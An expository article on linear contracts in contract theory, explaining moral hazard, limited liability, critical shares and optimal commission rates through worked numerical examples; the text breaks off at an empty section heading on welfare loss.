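# Linear contracts under hidden action and limited liability

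## The delegated task: hidden effort, visible results and a promise to pay

A linear contract pays the person who does a task a fixed fraction of what the task brings in. A salesperson who keeps ten percent of his sales has such a contract, which economists also call a pure commission. Linear contracts are a topic in contract theory, the part of microeconomics that deals with agreements between people whose interests and information differ. Economists built the theory's main models in the 1970s and early 1980s, and two of them, Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, received the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their contributions. Much of the theory concerns a simple situation in which a principal ("she") pays an agent ("he") to do a task. She sees how the task turned out but not what he did, and she can never take money from him if it turned out badly. The problem is to decide what she should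 promise to pay him.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) introduces the situation with a salesperson who decides how much effort to put into promoting each of his company's products, which earn different margins. The company may be unable to observe his effort, but it can count the orders he brings in. If harder work tends to produce more orders, and orders for the more profitable products, it makes sense for the company to tie his pay to the orders. They are still a noisy sign of effort, because they also depend on luck.

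Economists call the resulting incentive problem moral hazard. The principal enjoys the reward while the agent bears the cost of producing it, and a flat fee does nothing to align their interests because the agent collects it however little he does. The problem also arises outside sales. A car owner with full insurance may park in a bad neighbourhood, since the insurer pays for the theft. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a website owner who hires a designer through an online platform for a lump sum and cannot tell how much work went into the site. It also distinguishes hidden action from hidden type, where the principal does not know what kind of party he is dealing with, as when an auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder.

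### Actions, rewards and payments

In the formal model, an action is defined by its cost to the agent and the probability it gives each result. Other physical details drop out, as Carroll (2015) explains in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, so it makes no difference whether the salesperson telephones his customers or visits them unless the cost or the probabilities change. The cost c may be money he spends or the unpleasantness of effort expressed in money. The principal's reward x is the amount a result is worth to her. An action's expected reward R is the average of these rewards, weighted by the action's probabilities. Its welfare, R − c, is the total gain the two parties can divide if the agent takes it.

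In a contract, the principal promises the agent a payment t(x) for each possible reward x. The payments depend on rewards because she cannot observe his actions. They cannot be negative, a restriction called limited liability, so she cannot fine the agent or charge him in advance.

If the reward is x, the agent gets t(x) − c and the principal gets x − t(x). Neither knows x beforehand, so both consider averages. If an action leads to an average payment of T, the agent expects T − c and the principal expects R − T. These add up to R − c, which doesn't depend on T. The payment therefore only moves money from one party to the other, and a contract can change welfare only by changing which action the agent takes.

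Events follow a fixed order, which Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, lays out for the standard model:

1. The principal announces a contract.
2. The agent accepts it or walks away.
3. If he accepts, he chooses an action and bears its cost, out of the principal's sight.
4. Chance determines the reward, with the probabilities that belong to his action.
5. The principal receives the reward and makes the payment she promised for it.

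Since the principal moves first, she works out which action would leave the agent best off under each contract she might announce, and then compares the profits she would make. A contract implements an action if the agent, choosing what is best for himself, takes that action.

### An example with three actions

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. The agent has three actions, and the reward can be 0, 1 or 7.

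| Action | Cost c | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Expected reward R | Welfare R − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

The last two columns follow from the others. For action 2, R is ½ · 1 + ½ · 7 = 4, and subtracting the cost of 1 leaves 3. For action 3, R is 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 7 = 6, and subtracting the cost of 2 leaves 4. For the salesperson, action 1 could be staying at home, action 2 making the usual calls, and action 3 making the calls and following up on each. Following up raises his cost by one unit and the expected reward by two, so the two parties together do best if he does it.

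The reward gives the principal only partial evidence about which action the agent took. A reward of 0 proves that he took action 1. A reward of 1 is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, but both actions can produce a reward of 1 or 7.

If she could see his action, she could promise 2 for action 3 and nothing for anything else. This would just cover his cost and leave her the remaining 4. Because she cannot see it, she might try paying 2 whatever happens. The agent would then keep 2 by staying at home, 1 by taking action 2 and nothing by taking action 3, so he would stay at home and she would lose 2.

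Now suppose the principal announces the contract (0, 1, 3): she pays 0 if the reward is 0, 1 if it is 1, and 3 if it is 7. Action 1 brings the agent nothing and costs him nothing. Action 2 brings an average payment of ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2, which leaves him 1 after his cost. Action 3 brings 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 3 = 8/3, which leaves him only 2/3. He takes action 2, and the principal's profit is 4 − 2 = 2.

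The principal would have preferred action 3, which under the same contract would have given her 6 − 8/3, or about 3.33. But the two higher payments differ by only 2, which is too little to make the agent choose it. Moving from action 2 to action 3 shifts one third of the probability from a reward of 1 to a reward of 7. This raises the agent's expected payment by 2/3, while the extra effort costs him 1. For the effort to be worthwhile, the payment for a reward of 7 has to exceed the payment for a reward of 1 by at least 3.

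### Commitment

The principal commits to her contract, meaning that she fixes the payments before the agent acts and keeps to them afterwards. Without this commitment, she would gain 3 by paying the agent nothing once he had done the work and the reward of 7 had come in. An agent who expected that would not work, and both would end up with zero.

Commitment also obliges the principal to pay according to the reward even when she is sure what the agent did. Under (0, 1, 3) she can do the same arithmetic as the agent and conclude that he will take action 2. If the reward is 1, she knows that he did the same work as he would have done for a reward of 7, but she still pays him 1 instead of 3. Georgiadis makes this point about the standard model in general. She learns nothing new about the agent's action when she makes the lower payment, whose purpose is to influence his choice before he makes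 it.

In practice a court often enforces the promise, but only if it can verify the result. Recorded orders are easier to verify than a supervisor's opinion that someone has been a good colleague. Georgiadis describes a separate line of research on cases that are hard to verify, in which the principal may break her promise and only the prospect of future dealings gives her a reason to keep it. In the model that W. Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson published in 1989, the agent responds to one unpaid bonus by doing the minimum ever after, so the principal pays as long as the bonus costs her less than the relationship is worth. The basic theory of linear contracts treats the promise as binding.

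### Risk and the right to refuse

Both parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money, not how much it varies. Under the contract (0, 1, 3), action 2 pays the agent 1 or 3 with equal chances, and he values this the same as a certain 2. Risk neutrality is a fair description of a large company with thousands of orders, but a stronger assumption for a salesperson who pays his household bills out of his commission. In the other classic version of the model, which Holmström studied in 1979, the agent is risk averse and dislikes variation, so the principal must weigh the incentive she gives him against the insurance he would like. With a risk-neutral agent this conflict disappears, and incentives are expensive for the principal because payments cannot be negative.

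The agent can decline the contract. In Georgiadis's account, he then gets his outside option, typically the value of a job elsewhere, so a contract must offer him at least as much. The 2018 and 2026 papers by Dütting and co-authors set the outside option to zero and assume that the agent always has an action that costs him nothing, such as action 1 in the example. Payments are never negative, so that action never leaves him worse off than refusing, and he may as well accept every contract. He can still lose money on a particular occasion, because the guarantee covers only his expected earnings. If he took action 3 under (0, 1, 3) and the reward came out at 1, he would be paid 1 after incurring a cost of 2.

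### Ties

The last assumption is that if two actions leave the agent equally well off, he takes the one the principal prefers. This can matter a good deal to her. Under the contract (0, 1, 4), where the two higher payments differ by exactly 3, action 2 gives the agent an average payment of 2.5 at a cost of 1, and action 3 gives him 3.5 at a cost of 2. He is left with 1.5 in both cases, but the principal's profit is 1.5 under action 2 and 2.5 under action 3.

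According to *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), the contract that gives the principal the highest profit always leaves the agent indifferent between some of his options. If he strictly preferred the action she wanted, she could reduce the payments slightly without changing what he did.

The usual defence of the assumption is that the principal can break the tie herself at almost no cost. If she raises the top payment from 4 to 4.03, the agent prefers action 3 by 0.01, and she pays 0.025 more on average. Carroll defends it by reading a contract as a payment rule together with a recommended action. The agent follows the recommendation unless another action would leave him better off.

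Carroll adds that other ways of settling ties would give essentially the same results but could leave the principal without a best contract. In the example, suppose that the agent settled ties against her and that she kept the payment for a reward of 1 unchanged. A top payment of 4 would then not induce action 3, but any higher one would. She would want to pay as little above 4 as possible, but whatever amount she chose, a slightly smaller one still above 4 would be better for her.

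### The puzzle of the flat percentage

Nothing in this set-up favours paying a fixed fraction of the reward. A principal who knows the whole table of costs and probabilities can set the payment for each reward separately, and the contract (0, 1, 3) already departs from a flat rate, since it gives the agent all of a reward of 1 but only three sevenths of a reward of 7. Textbook models tend to predict contracts that are "more finely tuned to the environment", as Carroll and Meng (2016) put it in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, but many real contracts, including sales commissions, pay the same percentage throughout. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, suspected that the explanation for such contracts was "the great robustness of linear rules based on aggregates", meaning totals such as revenue or profit. They argued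 that an agent who can act in many ways can find and exploit the weak points of a complicated pay rule. But they were not satisfied that their own model made the case. In the same passage, which Carroll quotes at the start of his paper, they doubted that any "traditional Bayesian model", in which the principal attaches a probability to everything she does not know, could make it effectively.

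## How an agent responds to a fixed share, and how the best share is found

With a fixed share, the principal chooses only one number, α. She pays the agent αx for a reward of x, so an action with expected reward R and cost c gives him αR − c on average and leaves her (1 − α)R. In the three-action example, the expected rewards are 0, 4 and 6 and the costs are 0, 1 and 2, so the agent compares 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2 for actions 1, 2 and 3.

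Suppose the principal offers 40 percent, which means paying 0.4 for a reward of 1 and 2.8 for a reward of 7. The agent nets 0.6 from action 2 and 0.4 from action 3, so he takes action 2 and she earns 0.6 · 4 = 2.4. If she offers 60 percent, he nets 1.4 from action 2 and 1.6 from action 3, so he takes action 3 and she earns 0.4 · 6 = 2.4. Neither share is the best one. Instead of testing shares one by one, she can use a graph that shows which action the agent takes at every share.

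### The highest line

Dütting and colleagues (2018) plot the agent's payoff against the share α. Each action's payoff, αR − c, is a straight line with slope R. It rises from −c at α = 0, where the agent bears the cost and receives nothing, to R − c, the action's welfare, at α = 1. At any given share, the agent takes the action whose line is highest.

| Share α | Action 1: 0 | Action 2: 4α − 1 | Action 3: 6α − 2 | Agent takes | Principal's profit |
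|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | action 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | action 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | action 2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | action 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | action 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | action 3 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | action 3 | 0 |

The upper envelope of the lines follows the highest line at each share. In the example, it is flat at zero up to a share of 1/4, rises at rate 4 up to a share of 1/2, and then rises at rate 6 up to a share of 1, where its height is 4. The height of the envelope is the agent's expected payoff, and the line it follows at each share gives his action. No share can implement an action whose line never reaches the envelope.

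The envelope only ever bends upwards, since a flatter line can overtake a steeper one only from right to left. The slope of a line is the action's expected reward, so a larger share never moves the agent to an action with a lower R. The same holds for cost and welfare, and a short calculation proves all three. Suppose he takes an action with reward R and cost c at share α, and one with reward R′ and cost c′ at a larger share α′. Since he chose the best action each time,

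αR − c ≥ αR′ − c′ and α′R′ − c′ ≥ α′R − c.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (α′ − α)(R′ − R) ≥ 0, so R′ is at least R. The first inequality then gives c′ − c ≥ α(R′ − R), so the cost does not fall. The second gives c′ − c ≤ α′(R′ − R). Since α′ is at most 1, the cost rises by no more than the reward, so welfare does not fall either.

At α = 1 the agent's payoff is R − c, so he takes the action with the highest welfare. The principal gains nothing, because she has given the whole reward away. She wants to give the agent the smallest share that still leads him to take a good action.

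### Critical shares

The agent switches from one action to the next where their lines cross. Take two neighbouring actions on the envelope, the lower with reward R and cost c and the higher with R′ and c′. He is indifferent between them when αR − c = αR′ − c′, and solving for α gives the critical share:

α = (c′ − c) / (R′ − R).

This is the extra cost of the higher action divided by the extra reward it brings. The agent bears all of the extra cost but receives only a fraction α of the extra reward, so the move is worthwhile for him once α reaches this ratio. In the example the critical shares are (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1/4 for the move from action 1 to action 2, and (2 − 1)/(6 − 4) = 1/2 for the move from action 2 to action 3. He takes action 1 for any share below 1/4, action 2 from 1/4 up to but not including 1/2, and action 3 from 1/2 onwards. At a critical share he is indifferent and takes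 the action the principal prefers, which is the one with the higher expected reward because she keeps the same fraction of either.

The formula applies only to neighbouring actions on the envelope. The lines of actions 1 and 3 also cross, at a share of 1/3, but at that share both actions give the agent a payoff of zero, while action 2 gives him 1/3. The crossing therefore lies below the envelope and does not affect his choice.

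Adding a fixed payment to the share would not change the agent's choice. An affine contract, which pays αx + β, raises every line by the same β, so the lines still cross at the same points. A positive β only costs the principal that amount.

### Actions that no share can implement

Dütting and colleagues give a small example in which one action never reaches the envelope. Three actions lead with certainty to rewards of 1, 3 and 6, at costs of 0, 1 and 2, so the agent's payoffs are α, 3α − 1 and 6α − 2. The middle action is at least as good for him as the cheapest one only if α is at least 1/2, and at least as good as the most expensive one only if α is at most 1/3. No share satisfies both, so he switches directly from the first action to the third at a share of 2/5.

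The principal could still get the agent to take the middle action with another kind of contract. If she paid 1 for a reward of 3 and nothing for any other reward, the agent would be indifferent between the first and the middle action and would take the one she prefers. A fixed share can't do this, because it must pay him twice as much for a reward of 6 as for a reward of 3, and going from 3 to 6 takes only one more unit of effort. Any share large enough to make him give up the first action also makes him prefer the action that yields 6 to the middle one.

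Along the envelope, the cost of each additional unit of reward must rise from one action to the next. Here it falls, from 1/2 on the first step to 1/3 on the second. An agent who took the first action six times out of ten and the third action four times out of ten would produce an average reward of 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 6 = 3, the same as the middle action, at an average cost of 0.8 instead of 1. So for any share, at least one of the two outer actions leaves him better off than the middle one.

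An action can also be impossible to induce with a share of at most 1 because its extra cost exceeds its extra reward. Suppose the agent in the main example had a fourth action that cost 5 and produced a reward of 7 for certain. Its critical share against action 3 would be (5 − 2)/(7 − 6) = 3, so the principal would have to pay three times the reward to make him take it. Action 4 would have a welfare of 2, compared with 4 for action 3, and raising the share to at most 1 never moves the agent to an action with lower welfare.

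### The principal's profit

The principal's profit is (1 − α)R, where R is the expected reward from the action the agent takes at share α. Between consecutive critical shares his action stays the same, so her profit falls linearly in α, at rate R. At the next critical share he switches to an action with a higher R, and her profit jumps up.

In the example, the principal's profit is zero for any share below 1/4. It jumps to 3 at 1/4, falls towards 2 as the share approaches 1/2, jumps back to 3 there, and then declines to zero at a share of 1. The agent's payoff has kinks but no jumps. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (2023) likewise notes that the principal's profit, unlike the agent's payoff, is not "well-behaved". Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, gets around the jumps by working with the expected reward, which never falls as the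 share rises.

Each jump in the principal's profit equals the increase in welfare, because the agent earns the same from both actions at a critical share. At 1/4, welfare and her profit both rise from 0 to 3. At 1/2, welfare rises from 3 to 4 and her profit from 2 to 3. Dütting and colleagues use this fact to bound how much profit the principal can lose by offering a fixed share instead of the best contract of any shape.

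Because of the saw-tooth shape, the principal loses much less by paying slightly too much than by paying slightly too little. With a share of 0.27 instead of 0.25 she still earns 0.73 · 4 = 2.92, but with 0.23 the agent stays at home and she earns nothing. Dütting and colleagues call the upward direction "safe" in their 2026 introduction. If she overshoots the best share by ε, she loses at most ε times the expected reward at that share, because the agent's new action yields at least as high an expected reward as the old one. This helps a principal who has to estimate the critical share from imperfect data.

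### Finding the best share

Since profit falls everywhere except at the critical shares, the best share must be one of them. The lowest share that implements an action is always the most profitable way to get it. The principal can therefore find the best share in a few steps:

1. Write down the expected reward R and cost c of every action. Start from the costless action with the highest R, which is what the agent does at a share of 0.
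2. For every action with a higher expected reward than the current one, divide the extra cost by the extra reward. The smallest ratio is the next critical share, and the action it belongs to is the next one on the envelope. If two actions tie, take the one with the higher R. Drop any action whose expected reward lies between the current action's and the next one's, because no share can implement it.
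3. Repeat from the new action until no action with a higher reward is left, or until the smallest ratio is above 1.
4. Compute (1 − α)R at each critical share, including 0, and choose the share with the highest profit.

In the example, the ratios from action 1 are 1/4 for action 2 and 2/6 = 1/3 for action 3. Action 2 comes next because its ratio is smaller. The only remaining ratio, from action 2 to action 3, is 1/2. The profits at the critical shares 0, 1/4 and 1/2 are 1 · 0 = 0, 3/4 · 4 = 3 and 1/2 · 6 = 3. With n actions, there are at most n critical shares to compare and at most n(n − 1)/2 ratios to compute, or about half a million divisions for a thousand actions.

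The principal earns 3 at a share of either 1/4 or 1/2. At 1/4, the agent takes action 2, welfare is 3, and his pay just covers his cost. At 1/2, he takes action 3, welfare is 4, and his pay exceeds his cost by 1. A principal who cares only about her own profit is indifferent between the two shares, but one who also cares at all about the agent or total welfare would choose 1/2.

Her profit is the same at both shares because two effects cancel. Raising the share from 1/4 to 1/2 increases the expected reward by 2, and she keeps half of that, a gain of 1. But the higher share also applies to the reward of 4 she was already getting, and an additional quarter of 4 is a loss of 1. This second effect makes high shares expensive and the best share sensitive to the agent's costs. If action 3 cost him 1.9 instead of 2, its critical share would be 0.45 and she would earn 3.3 from it. If it cost 2.1,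 the critical share would be 0.55 and she would earn only 2.7, so she would offer 1/4 instead. A change of 0.1 in his cost changes her profit from action 3 by 0.3, because the share that covers his extra cost applies to the whole reward. In the original example, the best contract of any shape gives her 3.5, which is more than she earns with either share.

### An agent who combines tasks

The list of actions is often much longer than three. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, reviews a model in which a project is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent can do any combination of several tasks to raise the chance of success. Each combination is an action with its own line, so n tasks give 2ⁿ lines.

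If each task adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, the agent takes up a task once their share of the value it adds covers its cost. In one of Feldman's examples, three tasks add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so the agent takes them up at shares of 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, 0.1/0.2 = 1/2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As the share rises, the agent chooses only four of the eight possible combinations, including doing nothing. The principal's profits at the three positive critical shares are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2, so she offers 1/2 and gets the first two tasks.

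Tasks can also overlap, so that doing one makes another less useful. In a second example from Feldman, task A alone gives a success probability of 0.25 and task B alone gives 0.5, but the two together give only 0.55. Task C adds 0.25 to any combination. The costs are 0.0125 for A, 0.0375 for B and 0.125 for C.

| Critical share | Tasks the agent does | Chance of success | Total cost | Principal's profit |
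|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.2375 |
| 0.10 | B | 0.50 | 0.0375 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | A and B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.4125 |
| 0.50 | A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.175 | 0.40 |

The agent does task A at a share of 0.05, drops it for task B at 0.10, and takes it up again at 0.25. The expected reward and total cost of his work rise at every step, as they must, but his effort on a particular task can fall when his share rises. The principal's best share is 0.10, although the agent then does only one of the three tasks.

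With many tasks, writing down every line is impractical. Feldman describes a method that avoids this and needs only a way to find the agent's best combination at a given share. Mark Eisner and Dennis Severance published it in 1976 for a different problem. In the three-action example, the method starts at the two ends, where the agent takes action 1 at a share of 0 and action 3 at a share of 1. The lines of these two actions cross at 1/3, so the next step is to check his choice there. He takes action 2, so there is a critical share on each side of 1/3. The lines of actions 1 and 2 cross at 1/4, and those of actions 2 and 3 cross at 1/2. No other action leaves him better off at either share, so the search ends. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of critical shares.

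*Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026) gives two conditions for this approach to be practical: there must not be too many critical shares, and the agent's best response must be quick to compute. Both hold when the tasks reinforce each other. The agent then never drops a task as his share rises, so n tasks give at most n critical shares. Both also hold for a well-studied class of substitutes that includes the two examples above, where the number of critical shares grows at most with the square of n. But Feldman reports a case with diminishing returns (each task adds less the more the agent is already doing) in which every possible combination of tasks reaches the envelope. With 20 tasks, there are then more than a million critical shares.

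### Only the averages matter

The method uses only two numbers for each action, its expected reward and its cost. Individual rewards and their probabilities matter only because they determine the expected reward. Dütting and colleagues state formally that if the actions in two settings have the same expected rewards and costs, the agent makes the same choice in both at every share, and the principal earns the same profit.

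For example, suppose that action 2 produced a certain reward of 4 and action 3 a certain reward of 6, instead of a gamble between 1 and 7. The lines would still be 4α − 1 and 6α − 2, the critical shares would still be 1/4 and 1/2, and the principal's profit would still be 3 at both. A principal who uses a fixed share therefore does not need to know how likely each result is if she knows each action's average reward. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues count this among the reasons why linear contracts are robust. This assumes that both parties are risk neutral, since an agent who disliked variation would prefer the certain reward of 6 to the gamble.

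The same property means that a principal who pays a fixed share cannot use the information in the results. If the agent's actions led with certainty to rewards of 4 and 6, the reward would reveal his action. The principal could then earn 4, as much as if she observed the action directly, by paying 2 only when the reward is 6. Under a fixed share she would still earn only 3.

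## What limited liability does

In the three-action example, the principal earns 3.5 from the best contract of any shape, 0.5 less than the welfare of 4 that the best action produces. She loses this 0.5 only because her payments to the agent cannot be negative. If she could charge him, she would earn the whole 4, and she would need to know only how much welfare his work can produce.

### Selling the project

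Suppose the principal announces the contract t(x) = x − 4. The agent pays her 4 and keeps the reward. His expected payoff is −4 if he stays at home, 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 if he takes action 2, and 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 if he takes action 3. He takes action 3, which is as good for him as refusing the contract, and she receives 4 whatever the reward is.

Economists call this selling the project, or the firm, to the agent. The contract is affine, with a share of 1 and a fixed payment of −4. An agent with a share of 1 takes the action with the highest welfare, and the fixed payment moves that welfare to the principal. According to Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts*, an early version of his 1983 article, Harris and Raviv proved that a contract of this form is best for the principal when nothing limits the agent's losses.

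Other contracts would also give her 4. With a share of 1/2, the agent takes action 3 and nets 1, so she could charge him an entry fee of 1 and earn 3 + 1. Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010) give the general argument in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*. If a contract leaves the agent with more than he needs to accept it, the principal can cut every payment by the same amount, without changing how he ranks the actions, until his expected pay just covers his cost. Without limited liability, hidden action therefore costs a principal nothing when the agent is risk neutral.

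But the agent has to be able to bear the losses. Under t(x) = x − 4, he gains 1 in five cases out of six. In the sixth, the reward is 1, and he has paid 4 and spent 2 on effort, so he loses 5. A risk-neutral agent with savings accepts this gamble because its average payoff is zero. An agent with less than 4 can't pay the price in advance. Sappington points out that no one else will insure him if the principal does not, because an outside insurer who sees no more than she does could profit only from a policy that would also be profitable for her. Dütting and colleagues (2018) note that salespeople do not usually buy the company they work for.

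The agent must also stay bound to the contract when the project goes badly. *Buying Opinions* (2022) finds that selling the project generally fails if an agent paid to gather information can quit after learning part of the answer. Something similar happens in the three-action example if the agent can hand over a reward of 1 and owe nothing more. The contract x − 4 then pays him 0, 0 and 3 for rewards of 0, 1 and 7, which makes it a debt contract. He still takes action 3, but he now nets 0.5, and the principal earns 3.5.

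### Where the rent comes from

The half unit that the agent keeps is a rent, meaning that he earns it on top of his cost and his outside option. Its source is easier to see in a task with two actions and two results, the case that Balmaceda and colleagues work through first. Suppose that a project succeeds with probability 1/4 if the agent idles, at no cost to him, and 3/4 if he works, at a cost of 1. Working raises the chance of success by 1/2, so it is worthwhile for him only if the payment for success exceeds the payment for failure by at least 2.

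If the principal could fine the agent, she would pay him 3/2 for success and charge him 1/2 for failure. His average pay would be 1 if he worked, exactly his cost, and 0 if he idled. When payments cannot be negative, the cheapest contract with the same difference between payments pays 2 for success and 0 for failure. He then earns 3/4 · 2 = 3/2 on average if he works, which leaves him a rent of 1/2 after his cost. The principal cannot take back this rent, because he would idle if she paid less for success, and she is not allowed to charge him for failure.

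The rent equals 1/4 · 2, the amount the agent would expect to collect if he idled. Working must leave him at least that much after its cost, or he would idle. If idling is free and succeeds with probability p, and working costs c and succeeds with probability q, the rent is pc/(q − p). It is large when success often comes without effort, or when effort makes little difference. It is zero when nothing succeeds without effort. The agent in the three-action example earned no rent at a share of 1/4 because his alternative was to stay at home, which never produces a reward.

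A rent by itself only moves money from the principal to the agent, but her wish to avoid paying it can reduce welfare. Let success be worth 2.8 to her. Welfare is 1/4 · 2.8 = 0.7 if the agent idles and 3/4 · 2.8 − 1 = 1.1 if he works. She earns 0.7 by paying nothing and letting him idle, but only 3/4 · (2.8 − 2) = 0.6 by paying him 2 for success. She therefore lets him idle, although his work would raise welfare by 0.4.

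### An agent who chooses how hard to work

The same thing happens by degrees when effort is adjustable. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that the agent chooses the probability of success e, between 0 and 1, at a cost of e²/2. Welfare is e − e²/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at e = 1.

With a share α, the agent chooses e to maximise αe − e²/2. His marginal benefit from effort is α and his marginal cost is e, so he sets e = α. The principal earns (1 − α)α on average, which is highest at α = 1/2. The project then succeeds half the time, and she earns 1/4 on average. The agent receives 1/4 on average and bears an effort cost of 1/8, which leaves him a rent of 1/8. Welfare is 3/8, a quarter below the maximum of 1/2.

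No other contract does better. With only two results, a contract consists of a payment s for success and a payment f for failure. The agent sets e = s − f, because that is what he gains by succeeding. The principal's profit is

e(1 − s) − (1 − e)f = e − e² − f.

The principal can induce any e most cheaply by setting f to zero. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so a contract that pays s for success and nothing for failure gives the agent a fixed share of the value. Restricting her to linear contracts therefore loses nothing, and the loss of 1/8 comes entirely from limited liability. Dütting and colleagues (2026) mention as a general fact that linear contracts are optimal when there are two results. This depends on failure being worth nothing to the principal, since otherwise a fixed share would also pay the agent for failing.

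The principal stops at e = 1/2 because extra effort costs her twice what it costs the agent. To get effort e, she must pay e for each success, or e² on average, while his cost is only e²/2. Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016), in *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*, compare her to a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market. In this comparison, the agent supplies a chance of success and she pays a price per unit. To buy more, she has to raise the price on all the units she was already buying, so she buys less than would be efficient.

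### Allowing small fines

How much the principal loses depends on the lowest payment the contract can set. In the same example, if she can fine the agent for failure up to some limit, he will still refuse the contract unless he expects a payoff of at least zero.

| Largest fine | Payment for success | Payment for failure | Chance of success | Principal's profit | Agent's rent | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
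| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 1/8 | 3/8 | −1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 2/9 | 4/9 | −2/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A fine of up to 1/8 does not raise welfare, because the principal lowers both payments by the amount of the fine and transfers that much of the agent's rent to herself. A fine of 1/8 takes all of his rent, so he would refuse a larger one unless she compensated him. She therefore pays him more for success, which also makes him work harder. With a fine of 1/2, the threat of paying it makes him work hard enough to succeed for certain, so he never pays it.

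Sappington found this pattern in a richer model in *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent* (1983). His agent signs the contract, then learns how productive he will be, and then chooses how much to produce. In a numerical example, producing x costs him x² in bad conditions and x²/4 in good ones, and the two are equally likely. The efficient amounts are 1/2 and 2, respectively. If the principal sold him the project for 5/8, the full average welfare, he would lose 3/8 in bad conditions.

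If the agent may walk away without penalty, the principal has to pay him 1/4 for producing 1/2 in bad conditions. In good conditions he could produce the same 1/2 for only 1/16 and keep 3/16, so she must leave him a profit of at least 3/16 for producing 2. She does better by asking for only 2/7 in bad conditions. This reduces welfare in bad conditions, but it cuts his profit in good conditions from 3/16 to 3/49, and her average profit rises from 0.53 to 0.57. Sappington finds that as the limit on the agent's losses loosens, production moves back towards the efficient amounts and eventually reaches them.

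Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, returned to the simpler order of events, in which the agent acts before chance determines the result. The paper found that a debt contract is best if neither party may receive less as the result improves. An agent who does many tasks for the same principal can also make up for a bad result later. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) credits Chassang (2013) with a scheme of this kind, which uses a running debt to imitate the incentives of a linear contract.

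### Minimum wages, outside offers and private benefits

The floor can also be above zero, for example because of a minimum wage. In Carroll's model, where the principal knows only some of the agent's actions, the best contract then pays the minimum plus a share of the reward. In the effort example, a guaranteed minimum of m leaves the agent's effort at 1/2 and reduces the principal's profit to 1/4 − m. If m is above 1/4, she does not hire him, and the maximum possible welfare of 1/2 is lost.

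A good outside offer sets a lower limit on what the agent expects to earn after his costs, whereas a minimum wage sets a lower limit on each payment. Suppose that he could earn 2/9 elsewhere. A share of 1/2 leaves him only 1/8, so the principal has to improve the contract. If she added a fixed sum of 7/72 to make up the difference, she would earn about 0.15. If she raised the share to 2/3 instead, he would net 2/9 and she would earn 1/3 · 2/3 = 2/9, or about 0.22. The larger share makes him work harder, and the extra output covers part of the raise. Carroll uses the same reasoning to show that a linear contract remains optimal in his model when the agent has to be guaranteed a certain expected payoff.

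Private benefits are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent in the three-action example can stay at home and do a side job worth b to him. A fine for a reward of 0 could deter him, but limited liability rules it out, so he must expect at least b from any other action to choose it. Welfare is at most 4, so the principal can earn at most 4 − b from his work, and no contract is profitable if b is 4 or more. Similarly, in Carroll's model, no contract guarantees the principal anything if the largest possible private benefit is at least as great as the welfare of every known action. Carroll gives the example of an agent who might steal all the output, and says that the model does not suit such cases.

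### Limited liability and risk aversion

Besides limited liability, the other standard reason a principal cannot simply sell the project to the agent is the agent's risk aversion, which is central to the classic theory of Holmström (1979) and Grossman and Hart (1983). *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) treats the two as separate conflicts. Risk aversion creates a conflict between providing incentives and sharing risk, while limited liability creates one between providing incentives and limiting the agent's rent.

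Suppose instead that the agent has plenty of money but weighs each unit he loses twice as heavily as a unit he gains. In the three-action example, he will then pay at most 23/7, or about 3.29, for the project, so he would refuse a price of 4. If he pays 23/7, he gains 0.71 in money on average, but this only compensates him for the risk and leaves him no better off than if he had refused. The principal can do better by taking back some of the risk, though this weakens the agent's incentives. Under limited liability, by contrast, the agent's rent makes him better off, and the principal holds back because of the money she would have to give away.

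Limited liability is formally similar to risk aversion. Sappington notes that his agent behaves exactly like one who is risk neutral above the floor and infinitely averse to anything below it. A model can also include both. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) reports that Holmström considered limited liability in his 1978 and 1979 work. It also reviews a recent result that the best contract for a risk-averse agent with limited liability is linear when the principal wants little effort and has a kink when she wants more.

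### How much welfare can be lost

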